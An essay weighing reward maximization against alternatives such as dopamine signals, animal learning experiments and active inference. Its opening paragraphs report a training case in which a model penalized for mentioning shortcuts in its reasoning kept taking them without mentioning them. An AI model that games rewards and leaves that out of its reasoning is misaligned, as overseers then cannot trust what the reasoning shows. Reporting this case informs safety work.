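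"Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty of this kind was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Leaving a shortcut out of the reasoning could avoid the penalty, so the update made such omissions more likely. This explanation doesn't require the model to have wanted to hide anything.

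Google cites this case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, because engineers rely on that text to see how the model got its reward. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have thought the penalty was working.

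## Evidence from animals, people and brains

Engineers choose the reward for an AI system, but biologists have to infer the reward of a monkey or a rat from its behavior and brain activity. Their best-known evidence comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how the connections between them change.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected recordings from monkeys with temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto had developed in the 1980s. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made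 a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its usual rate just when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Across such experiments, 55 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

Neurons that simply reported reward would have kept responding to the juice. Schultz and colleagues proposed that these neurons instead signal the reward prediction error,

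δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount rate and V is the current estimate of the return. Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey corrects half of its error on each trial. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the value just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Value of the light so far | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
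|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Errors in predicting reward match the firing of dopamine neurons. They also explain an older finding called blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound later added to the light, because the food arrives as expected and there is no error to learn from. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when an expected reward arrived, and the rats then did learn about the added cue. In a 2006 study of people, Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues found that those who took a drug that raises dopamine won more money in a choice game than those who took one that blocks it.

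This is good evidence that brains use something like reinforcement learning, and engineers wrote down the equation before anyone compared it with these neurons. But the equation takes the reward r as given. The experimenters knew that a thirsty monkey wants juice, and the recordings don't show why juice counts as a reward or what else does.

### More than one kind of error

Schultz and colleagues themselves suspected that a single number would be enough only when an animal has few choices. An animal that can't tell which need a reward served might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

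Later experiments found dopamine signals that don't track reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was high or low. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when the mice moved and hardly responded to reward. The rise shrank as the mice learned which movement went with each sound, and grew again when they made a familiar movement after an unfamiliar noise. The signal therefore tracked how unexpected an action was, regardless of its value. When the researchers stimulated dopamine release in this region, the mice became more likely to repeat the action after the same sound.

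A defender of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can accommodate this result, because the second signal probably helps the animal get more reward even though it is not about reward. Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model could not learn the task from these action errors alone. The errors helped only alongside reward errors, by turning repeatedly rewarded choices into habits.

Even reward signals can differ between regions. According to *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025), dopamine in another part of the striatum reflects the reward minus only the part of the prediction that comes from the stimulus. Suppose a mouse expects 0.8 of a reward, 0.5 because of what it sees and 0.3 because of a habit of expecting rewards on that side. If it then receives 1, the error against the full prediction is 0.2, but the error in this region is 0.5.

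The learning rule is also in question. In standard models, an animal learns more when it gets more pairings of a cue and a reward in an hour. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found instead that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time since the last one. By this rule, six rewards ten minutes apart teach as much as sixty rewards one minute apart. The proposed explanation is that the brain works backward from each reward to what preceded it.

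Researchers disagree about how much of the original theory still holds. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience and show that small changes to the theory can explain some of the exceptions. For example, dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the theory can explain if value increases steeply near the goal. They argue that other exceptions need a different theory, and that the field is probably moving toward one. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) concludes more conservatively that recent work has complicated the picture "without overturning it". Both papers give reward prediction errors an important role, but neither supports the idea that dopamine sends one number with one meaning to the whole brain.

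### Rats that learned without food

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with fourteen junctions, one trial a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from day 11 onward. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* recounts that on day 12 the third group did as well as the group that had been fed there all along. If food strengthens the turns that lead to it, the third group should have started to improve on day 11 and caught up slowly. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout without a reward and used this knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

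The conclusion may be too strong. Ormrod (2008) points out that the unfed rats also made somewhat fewer errors over time, so something may have been rewarding them, possibly getting out of the maze. But a slight reward for leaving the maze does not easily explain why food made such a difference in a single day. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticized the common claim that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary. Tolman's further idea that rats have something like a map is also less secure than textbooks suggest. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) found that his separate experiment on shortcuts replicates poorly.

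Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can answer that the rats were learning a model of the maze. An agent that knows where each path leads can plan a route as soon as it learns where the food is, so learning the layout prepares it to earn reward.

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food disgusting by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. A rat that stores only the value of pressing should keep pressing until it experiences the bad result, while a rat with a model should stop sooner because it knows what pressing produces. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that moderately trained rats did press less, even in a test where no food came. Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Rats evidently have both kinds of control and rely more on habit with practice.

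This supports the defenders' account of what the model is for, but it doesn't explain where the model comes from. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) studied this in rats, using four neutral cues. The rats first experienced A followed by B, and C followed by D, without any food. The researchers then gave them food after B but not after D. In the final test, rats with normal brain function went to the food port more during A than during C, although neither cue had ever come directly before food. They must have combined what they learned in the first stage with what they learned in the second.

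During the first lesson, dopamine rose at every cue, then declined as the cues became familiar. It declined faster for B and D, which the rats could predict because A and C came first, than for A and C. When the researchers reversed the order in another group, the responses to B and D returned at once. Novelty alone can't explain this, because the rats had encountered all four cues equally often. The dopamine signal apparently included an error in predicting the next cue.

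Such prediction errors could help build the model a defender needs. But then the brain is learning directly from prediction errors, and reward explains only why a brain that learns this way is useful. A defender could call each surprise a small reward, but would then have to give up the claim that the rats learned in order to get food.

### The pigs that stopped saving

Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements. By 1961, when they published "The Misbehavior of Organisms", they had worked with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food for every four or five coins. The pigs learned quickly, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about six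 feet, and so it went short of food. Making the pigs hungrier didn't help. Raccoons given two coins rubbed them together and dipped them into the container without letting go, as if they were washing food. The Brelands called this instinctive drift.

In latent learning, animals learn without an obvious reward. The pigs' behavior is harder to explain because they lost a reward they already knew how to get. A defender can appeal to innate knowledge, which "Reward is enough" predicts every animal will have. But if rooting came only from a useful starting assumption, experience should have corrected it, and the pigs instead got worse with practice. Saying that rooting must be rewarding in itself explains the behavior too easily, much as Skinner's looser uses of reinforcement did.

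A better explanation combines learning with an innate response. As training goes on, a coin becomes a reliable sign of food, and pigs treat signs of food as food. This explains why the rooting developed gradually and why hunger didn't stop it. It also predicts that the form of the misbehavior depends on the reward, which Herbert Jenkins and Bruce Moore confirmed with pigeons in 1973. When a lighted key signaled grain, the birds pecked it as if eating, and when it signaled water, they made drinking movements.

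In 1969, David and Harriet Williams used a lighted key to signal grain, but canceled the grain whenever a pigeon pecked the key. The pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food. In nature, approaching signs of food usually leads an animal to food, so selection could well have favored the tendency. But it can override reward during an individual bird's life, and practice in the experiment never fully corrected it.

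### One reward for a whole songbird

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued from the design of brains in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). His example is a young bird that must learn its song by practicing and must also decide when to practice and when to look for food. He assumes that its brain can already judge how good a song sounds.

Suppose a beginner bird's song scores 0.2 out of 1, and foraging brings a reward of 0.5. If the reward for practice is the score, the beginner will forage instead, and only a bird that already sings well will practice. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the beginner will practice for a reward of 0.8, but worse notes will bring a larger reward, so it will learn to sing badly. Byrnes also considers rewarding improvement, but a slow learner would then get very little reward from practice, even though it needs the practice most.

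His solution uses two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward for a better song, while the part that chooses between practice and foraging gets more reward for practicing when the song is bad. He reports that evolution produced the same solution. Neural recordings support his account of the first signal. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues played noise over parts of zebra finches' songs, so that the birds seemed to hear themselves make mistakes. Dopamine neurons connected to a song area fired less after a distorted syllable, and more when the researchers left a syllable they often distorted unchanged.

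A single reward can do both jobs if it can depend on the recent past. Let a be the bird's recent average score and s its latest score, and let the reward for practice be (1 − a) + (s − a). A beginner with an average of 0.2 then gets 0.8 for an average attempt and 0.9 for one that scores 0.3. An expert with an average of 0.9 usually gets 0.1 and goes foraging. But a farsighted bird could do better by singing badly on purpose. If it keeps its average at 0.2, it can get 0.8 indefinitely, which is more than it would get from foraging. Separate signals avoid this problem because the part that controls the notes isn't rewarded for making practice more attractive. The example therefore gives a good reason for a brain to have several rewards, though it doesn't prove that a single one is impossible.

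A reward for attracting a mate would also make practice worthwhile, if the bird could foresee that practice would help. But the bird has no earlier courtship to learn from, and if it waited for one before practicing, it would start too late.

Byrnes gives a second reason why one reward should not train the whole brain. In his example, a camper named Ned opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If this bad experience adjusted every connection that contributed to it, Ned would become less keen on camping, which might be sensible, but he would also become less likely to open his eyes at a scuttling sound or to recognize a spider. Perception has to be accurate even when the news is bad, so brains train much of it on predictions of what the senses will report.

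He then argues that the claim in "Reward is enough" is obvious if the reward is reproductive success over many generations, since maximizing that was enough to produce perception and language. He considers the claim mostly false if the reward is the dopamine-based kind that an animal learns from during its life, because brains also use innate circuits, predictive learning and several separate teaching signals. He anticipates the reply that such a brain is still a reinforcement learner, only a more sophisticated one, and says he wouldn't object to that, although he didn't read the paper that way.

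Sutton remarked that reward is enough for the problem but not for the solution, which suggests that he meant what the reply says. The reply defends the hypothesis against the songbird evidence, since an agent may contain any machinery that helps it maximize reward. But a defender of the hypothesis still has to say which reward the whole bird is maximizing, and neither of the two signals in its brain is a good candidate.

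### What counts as a reward inside the body

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed an answer for basic needs in 2014. Their theory starts from homeostasis, the regulation of quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar around a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an event is the reduction in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

In a simple version with one need, the drive D is the square of the shortfall or excess. If an animal is 4 units short of food, a meal of 2 units reduces the drive from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12. If it is only 2 units short, the same meal gives a reward of 4. If it is already full, the meal takes it 2 units past the set point, and the reward is −4.

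Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time. If D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later drives, rearranging the sum gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it can raise the return only by reducing later drives. The result depends on discounting. With γ equal to 1, an animal that starved and then recovered completely would lose nothing, because later rewards would cancel the earlier losses.

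The theory explains how the same thing can be a reward at one time and a punishment at another. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a certain lever appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to retreat from the lever. They then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. A stored value for the lever would still have been negative, so the rats must have combined what they knew about the lever with what their bodies now needed.

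A homeostatic reward is much less open to the charge of circularity than one chosen to fit behavior, because a biologist can measure an animal's salt or water balance independently of its behavior. But it covers few of the things people pursue. In "Where Does Value Come From?" (2019), Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield pointed out that the natural world doesn't provide rewards the way a video game provides points. They suggested that people and other animals track where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions, and try to reduce the distance. A set point can then be a goal someone adopts, such as running five kilometers in 25 minutes. A time of 26 minutes would disappoint this runner but delight one who was hoping for 30. A researcher who pays a volunteer for fast times can't assume that the volunteer's goal is the money, a point Amir and colleagues make about experiments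 in general.

If people could set these goals entirely at will, they could aim for whatever they already had and be satisfied at once. Something must therefore constrain which goals people adopt, and without a theory of that constraint, the idea of self-set goals cannot predict much.

Filling the gap with further motives creates what Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, call the black-box problem. If people are said to explore because they have a need for competence, or to study because understanding is a reward, nobody has explained what the motive is or how it produces the behavior. It resembles a little person in the head who supplies the motivation. Murayama and Jach don't think such explanations are circular, because a need for competence predicts behavior that the original observations didn't include. They object that researchers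 stop looking once they have named the motive. They suggest that a motive like this may be a pattern people recognize in their own behavior and experience, rather than a cause. More basic mental processes would produce that pattern.

Their criticism also applies to Sutton's suggestion that human rewards probably include understanding the world, as long as nobody says how the brain measures understanding. It applies much less to a reward for learning progress, which specifies what the brain has to compute.

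In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised a certificate for drawing to some preschoolers who already liked to draw. One to two weeks later, when no certificate was offered, these children spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with 18 percent for children who had received a surprise certificate and 17 percent for those who had received none. If an outside reward simply added to the pleasure of drawing, the promise should not have reduced later interest. One possible explanation is that the promised group had come to expect a certificate and was disappointed, in which case the effect should fade as the children keep drawing and their expectations adjust. Another is that they had concluded that drawing was something one does for a prize, in which case the effect might last. Saying that drawing was rewarding doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

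### Mechanisms and choices

Brain recordings can show how an animal learns, but not whether it behaves *as if* it were maximizing a single reward. A songbird with several teaching signals might still divide its time exactly as it would to maximize one well-chosen reward, just as a company can maximize its profits while paying its drivers for punctuality and its accountants for accuracy. Conversely, an animal could lose food by following an instinct, as the pigeons did, even if its brain computed reward prediction errors perfectly. The dopamine findings also don't establish that reward is the right way to describe the whole system, because supporters of active inference interpret them differently.

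Choices are a better test of the as-if claim. In 2001, Thomas Waite offered gray jays raisins at different depths in a tube. The birds preferred one raisin near the entrance over two farther in, and the two over three that were farther still, but they did not prefer the one over the three. If each option had a fixed value, the first two preferences would have implied the third.

Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal maximizing its chance of survival can make intransitive choices like these, because the best choice may depend on its energy reserves and on which options it expects to meet later. The value of an option can therefore change from one choice to the next, so the bird's choices don't rule out a single reward. To find a true violation of transitivity, an experimenter would have to hold the bird's reserves and expectations constant across all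 three choices.

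## Active inference as a rival to reward maximization

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has spent two decades developing a theory of behavior that does not use reward. His free-energy principle holds that living things keep themselves intact by avoiding surprise, meaning observations that are improbable under a built-in model. He and his colleagues extended this principle into a theory of perception and choice called active inference, in which an agent acts to make its observations match its model of what it should observe. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) questioned whether explaining adaptive behavior requires reinforcement learning. If they are right, intelligence may have a goal other than maximizing reward.

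### Surprise and free energy

An animal can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. An animal that lasts must therefore spend most of its time in states that are typical of its kind. Surprise measures how untypical an observation is:

surprise = −ln p(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of the observation o under the agent's model of the world. Surprise is a mathematical quantity that the agent need not feel. An observation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

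An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to add up every way in which the observation could have come about. It can calculate the free energy F, which is never less than the surprise:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)]

Here s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is what the agent currently believes about it, and p(s | o) is what it ought to believe after the observation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. The agent can calculate F because F also equals the sum of two simpler terms. One is the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones, and the other measures how badly the new beliefs explain the observation.

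Suppose a squirrel thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fox is behind a bush. The bush rustles with probability 0.8 if the fox is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so a rustle has a surprise of −ln 0.32 ≈ 1.14. After hearing one, the squirrel should put the chance of a fox at 50 percent.

| Belief after the rustle | Cost of changing beliefs | Cost of a poor explanation | Free energy |
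|---|---|---|---|
| Fox still at 20 percent | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Fox now at 50 percent | 0.22 | 0.92 | 1.14 |

The squirrel's new belief reduces its free energy to the surprise itself, which is the lowest any belief can bring it. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) lists two other ways to reduce free energy: learning a better model and acting to change the observations. For example, the squirrel could move to a bush that isn't rustling.

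In active inference, acting is a way to make a prediction come true. A person's model predicts a body temperature of about 37 degrees. When she gets cold, she puts on a coat rather than revising the prediction.

### The dark room

If animals avoid surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and colleagues wrote that people invariably raise this objection when they first hear of the theory. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated it more recently, according to a review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

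The 2009 paper answers that the objection describes going to bed well, but that nobody can stay there for long, because hunger and thirst would eventually be surprising. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* later gave a more general answer, which is that surprise depends on the agent's model, not on how predictable its surroundings are. Suppose a squirrel's model says that squirrels spend 1 percent of their waking hours in the dark. Each such hour then has a surprise of 4.6, however monotonous the room is. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might well expect to be in the dark. If a bat's model puts the figure at 90 percent, each hour there has a surprise of only 0.1.

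This answers the objection, but it gives "expect" a second meaning. A prisoner who has spent a year in a dark cell expects tomorrow to be dark, and she is right. She "expects" light only in the sense that light is normal for humans, or that she wants it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, distinguish the two meanings by writing p(o) for what an agent predicts and p̃(o) for what it prefers. Natural selection could have supplied the preferences, such as an aversion to dehydration. These preferences would then play much the same role as the set points in Keramati and Gutkin's theory of homeostatic reward.

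### Expected free energy

A dislike of dark rooms doesn't explain why animals explore. For that, active inference uses the expected free energy of a plan, G, which the agent tries to make as low as possible:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The log preference of an observation is ln p̃(o). The information gain is how much the agent expects an observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. Finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69. Watching television static gives none, because each pattern is equally likely whatever the hidden state is, so this agent would not get stuck watching it as some curiosity-driven agents do.

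Suppose a hungry squirrel can eat a small snack, or look around to find out which of two trees has ripe nuts. The snack has a log preference of −1.0 and tells it nothing. Looking has a log preference of −1.5, because the squirrel stays hungry in the meantime, but it settles which tree has the nuts. (Only the differences between log preferences affect the choice, so the underlying probabilities don't have to add up to 1 here.)

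| Option | Expected log preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the snack | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Look for food | −1.5 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The squirrel looks, because 0.81 is lower than 1.0. But if its preferences were twice as strong, the snack would score 2.0 and looking would score 3.0 − 0.69 = 2.31, so the squirrel would eat instead.

A reward maximizer may also look before climbing. Suppose its rewards are the log preferences and it plans two steps. Climbing the tree with the nuts brings −0.2 and climbing the wrong one brings −4.0, so guessing without looking brings −2.1 on average.

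| Plan | First step | Second step | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack, then snack | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Look, then climb the right tree | −1.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 |
| Guess a tree, then climb the right one | −2.1 | −0.2 | −2.3 |

The best plan begins with looking, even though information itself earns no reward. With discounting, this holds if the discount rate is above 0.625. Exploration alone is therefore not evidence against reward maximization. The two agents differ when the information is useless. If the squirrel had only one step left, the reward maximizer would eat the snack, while the active inference agent would still look.

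### When the two theories agree

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent makes the choices that maximize reward. They turn a reward R into a preference with

p̃(s) ∝ exp(βR(s))

where β measures how strongly the agent cares about reward. In the limit where β is infinite, the agent prefers only the states with the highest reward, and information matters only for breaking ties. The agent must also know how its actions affect the world and infer hidden states exactly.

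Under these conditions, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to maximize reward only when it plans a single step, because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Its options include "look, then climb the left tree", which will be wrong half the time, but not "look, then climb whichever tree has the nuts". A newer form, called sophisticated inference, works backward from the last step and assumes the agent will choose well in every situation it might reach. Da Costa and colleagues proved that this form maximizes reward over any finite number of steps.

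This suggests that one job of the information term is to make up for an agent's inability to plan for what it might learn, so a better planner would need the term less. Suppose the squirrel in the example compares fixed two-step plans. Its best plan is to look and then eat the snack, with an expected free energy of 0.81 + 1.0 = 1.81, compared with 2.0 for two snacks. Once it has looked, it can plan again and climb the right tree. Without the information term, looking and then eating the snack would score 2.5, and the squirrel would never look. The best rewards for the simulated birds similarly made up for their poor memory and short plans.

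### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference often say that curiosity follows naturally from their theory, whereas reinforcement learning researchers have to add it by hand. Millidge and colleagues, who work on active inference themselves, showed that curiosity doesn't follow from minimizing future free energy alone. When the squirrel heard the rustle, its free energy included a penalty of 0.22 for changing its mind, but expected free energy counts a change of belief as a benefit. Millidge and colleagues derived what they consider the more natural extension of free energy to future observations, and found that it discourages an agent from seeking information. They proposed starting instead from the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which does yield a term that favors seeking information.

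The usual defense is an argument by contradiction. An agent that minimizes free energy must believe it will choose plans that minimize free energy. If it didn't, it would choose other plans and so would not minimize free energy. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, concede that this argument doesn't determine which formula to use for the future. In a revised version, they tell Millidge and colleagues that they keep the information term because active inference "deals with curious agents".

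That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it means researchers chose the formula partly because animals are curious. Reinforcement learning researchers add curiosity rewards for the same reason, so it is unfair to call only their additions ad hoc.

Researchers are still discussing the foundations of active inference. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, separates active inference from the free-energy principle and derives both perception and action without using expected free energy. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that existing programs mostly find plans with specialized search procedures. If the free-energy principle is right, planning should instead be a form of inference, like perception.

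### A car, a frozen lake and ten small games

Friston and colleagues tested their theory on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car has to park near the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It first has to back up the opposite hill to gain momentum.

The researchers began by designing an artificial landscape where the forces alone carried the car to the right place. For 16 trials, the agent rode in the car without acting and learned how it moved. They then put the agent in the ordinary landscape and let it act. It still expected the car to move as before, so it used the engine to make that happen, backing up and then climbing the hill. It also held its course in a simulated wind. When the researchers made the agent less confident in its expectations, the car rocked back and forth cautiously, then got stuck in a repetitive movement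 at the bottom, and finally stopped resisting gravity.

This shows that an agent can reach a goal without receiving a reward or learning a value function. But the researchers had already found the solution, which is to back up first, when they designed the training landscape. A reinforcement learner has to discover this for itself. The researchers optimized the landscape to match a "desired density" centered on the parking place, and they acknowledged that this contains an implicit cost function. In a later version of the experiment, described in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, they gave the agent an explicit cost function and it found the goal almost immediately.

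Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a frozen lake of nine squares. One of two squares held a Frisbee and the other a hole. An agent scored 100 if it reached the Frisbee within 15 moves and nothing if it fell in the hole. The active inference agent had log preferences of 4 for success and −4 for the hole, so it "expected" success about 3,000 (e⁸) times as strongly as falling in. In one version, the Frisbee and the hole never moved. In the other, they swapped places five times in 500 rounds. The table gives average scores.

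| Agent | Unchanging lake | Changing lake |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with 10 percent random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

In the changing lake, the agents differed in their models as well as their objectives. The active inference agent's model included the fact that there were two possible layouts, so when the Frisbee moved, the agent concluded that the layout had switched and recovered after one round. The Bayesian learner had no variable for the layout. It had to gather enough new evidence to outweigh all its old evidence, which took longer after each swap. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a better-designed Bayesian learner might do as well, so the gap of more than 30 points is evidence that a good model helps, but little evidence about which objective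 is better.

A separate test on the unchanging lake matched the active inference agent's preferences to the Bayesian learner's rewards. With 100 for the Frisbee and −100 for the hole, the Bayesian learner scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5. With a penalty for the hole and nothing for the Frisbee, both avoided the two squares and scored 0. With no rewards or preferences, the Bayesian learner scored 39.9 and the active inference agent 44.0. The Bayesian learner explored in that case too, because it chose its actions by sampling from its uncertain beliefs.

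More recent comparisons have the same difficulty. In 2025, Conor Heins and colleagues presented AXIOM, an active inference system that learned ten simple video games from only 10,000 steps of play each. It matched or beat two leading reinforcement learning systems given the same amount of experience. But AXIOM started with built-in assumptions about objects and how they interact, which suited the games, and the same team had designed the games. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks, though the studies it cites for this date from 2018 to 2021. Da Costa and colleagues described scaling up to harder problems as an unresolved issue, and active inference still has no success comparable to AlphaZero's.

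### Whether free energy can serve any goal

"Reward is enough" rejects free energy as an alternative because it can't direct an agent toward many different goals. (The paper refers to maximizing free energy, but the theory is about minimizing it.) An agent that only avoided surprise might therefore lack abilities that a particular goal demands, such as the social intelligence to find a mate or the tactical intelligence to deliver checkmate.

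Supporters reply that preferences encode goals. To make an agent play chess, a designer can give winning a high log preference and losing a low one. The 2012 paper *What is value* shows more generally how prior beliefs can replace the cost functions of control theory.

The reply works only if someone has chosen the agent's preferences. Otherwise the objection is correct, as another of Sajid and colleagues' experiments shows. Agents on the frozen lake began without preferences and learned to prefer whatever happened most often. Some kept falling into the hole, came to prefer it, and after a few rounds went straight there. Others came to prefer the Frisbee. Sajid and colleagues count both kinds as successful because each settled into consistent behavior. That may be a fair standard for an organism, but it doesn't help someone who wants the agent to get the Frisbee.

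Active inference becomes much more like reward maximization once preferences encode goals. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) presents the agent's preferences as an advantage because they are part of its own model, so engineers don't need to design a separate reward. But *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) argues that specifying the preferences amounts to designing a reward function. It adds that designers of large active inference systems often include the reward from a reinforcement learning environment among the system's observations and mark it as preferred.

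So active inference does little to weaken the argument from demand, since a squirrel with a strong log preference for being full still needs to remember where its nuts are. Active inference does challenge the claim that intelligence serves only to accumulate reward, because its agents also value information and, as the next example shows, may prefer a mixture of outcomes to the best one.

### One formula for both

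An active inference agent tries to match a preferred distribution of outcomes rather than get as much as possible of the outcome it prefers most. Suppose a squirrel's preferred distribution is 80 percent nuts and 20 percent berries, so its log preferences are −0.22 for nuts and −1.61 for berries. The squirrel can choose either guaranteed nuts or a lottery with an 80 percent chance of nuts and a 20 percent chance of berries. If it maximizes reward, with the log preferences as rewards, it takes the nuts, because they are worth −0.22 and the lottery is worth 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50. If it uses active inference, it minimizes expected free energy, which equals the divergence between the predicted and preferred distributions when it can see the outcome. The divergence is 0.22 for the nuts and 0 for the lottery, so it takes the lottery.

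Like the hospital that cared about each ward's average deliveries, the agent prefers a mixture to anything in it, so no single reward can express its goal. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) places active inference within the wider class of convex problems. An ordinary return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state, but in a convex problem the quantity to minimize can be a curved function of those frequencies, such as a divergence. In 2021, Tom Zahavy, Singh and colleagues showed that an ordinary reinforcement learner can solve convex problems if another algorithm keeps adjusting its reward as it learns. Reward maximization can therefore be a method for reaching such a goal even though no fixed reward defines it.

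*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega, Friston and colleagues, 2020) proposes an even broader framework. An agent has a target distribution over everything it might observe and represent, and it uses perception and action to bring the actual distribution closer to the target. If the target contains only a reward, in the form exp(r), the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it also contains a rich model that links observations to hidden states, the agent seeks information as well. The paper reports no experiments, but it shows that one target can combine a reward with a model, so a designer doesn't have to choose between two unrelated theories.

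### Whether the principle can be false

Critics call the reward-is-enough hypothesis empty, and the same objection can be made against a framework this broad. Hafner and colleagues admit that their divergence can describe any system that has settled down, "trivially by choosing its actual distribution as the target". The corresponding result for reward is the proof that every policy is optimal for some reward.

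Friston and colleagues similarly admitted in 2009 that calling a kind of organism optimal would be "tautological", since it exists because it keeps to a limited range of states and keeps to them because it exists. In a 2018 interview, Friston said that the free-energy principle can't be falsified and compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. In his view, one can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it.

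Sajid and colleagues say active inference avoids a circularity in reinforcement learning, where a woman goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, and coffee is rewarding because she goes to the café to get it. But explaining her trip by her expectation that she will be drinking coffee is just as circular if the trip is the only evidence for that expectation. Both theories need a test in new situations, like the one Meehl's Martian ran by moving the rat's seeds, and a specific active inference model can fail that test even if the general principle can't.

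### Paying for useless information

Most behavior fits both theories, because a farsighted reward maximizer also explores. In 2014, Robert Wilson and colleagues asked people to choose between two simulated slot machines, one of which they sometimes knew less about. People chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had only one. A reward maximizer should do the same, because it can use what it learns in later choices. The result doesn't rule out that people also like information for its own sake, which they would do even on the last choice.

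A better test is whether animals want information they can never use. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose between seeing a symbol that indicated how much water was coming and one that did not. The choice didn't affect the amount of water, but the monkeys strongly preferred the informative symbol. Active inference predicts this preference, which counts against the idea that the monkeys maximized water alone. But a defender of reward maximization can add a reward for information, as designers of curiosity-driven machines do.

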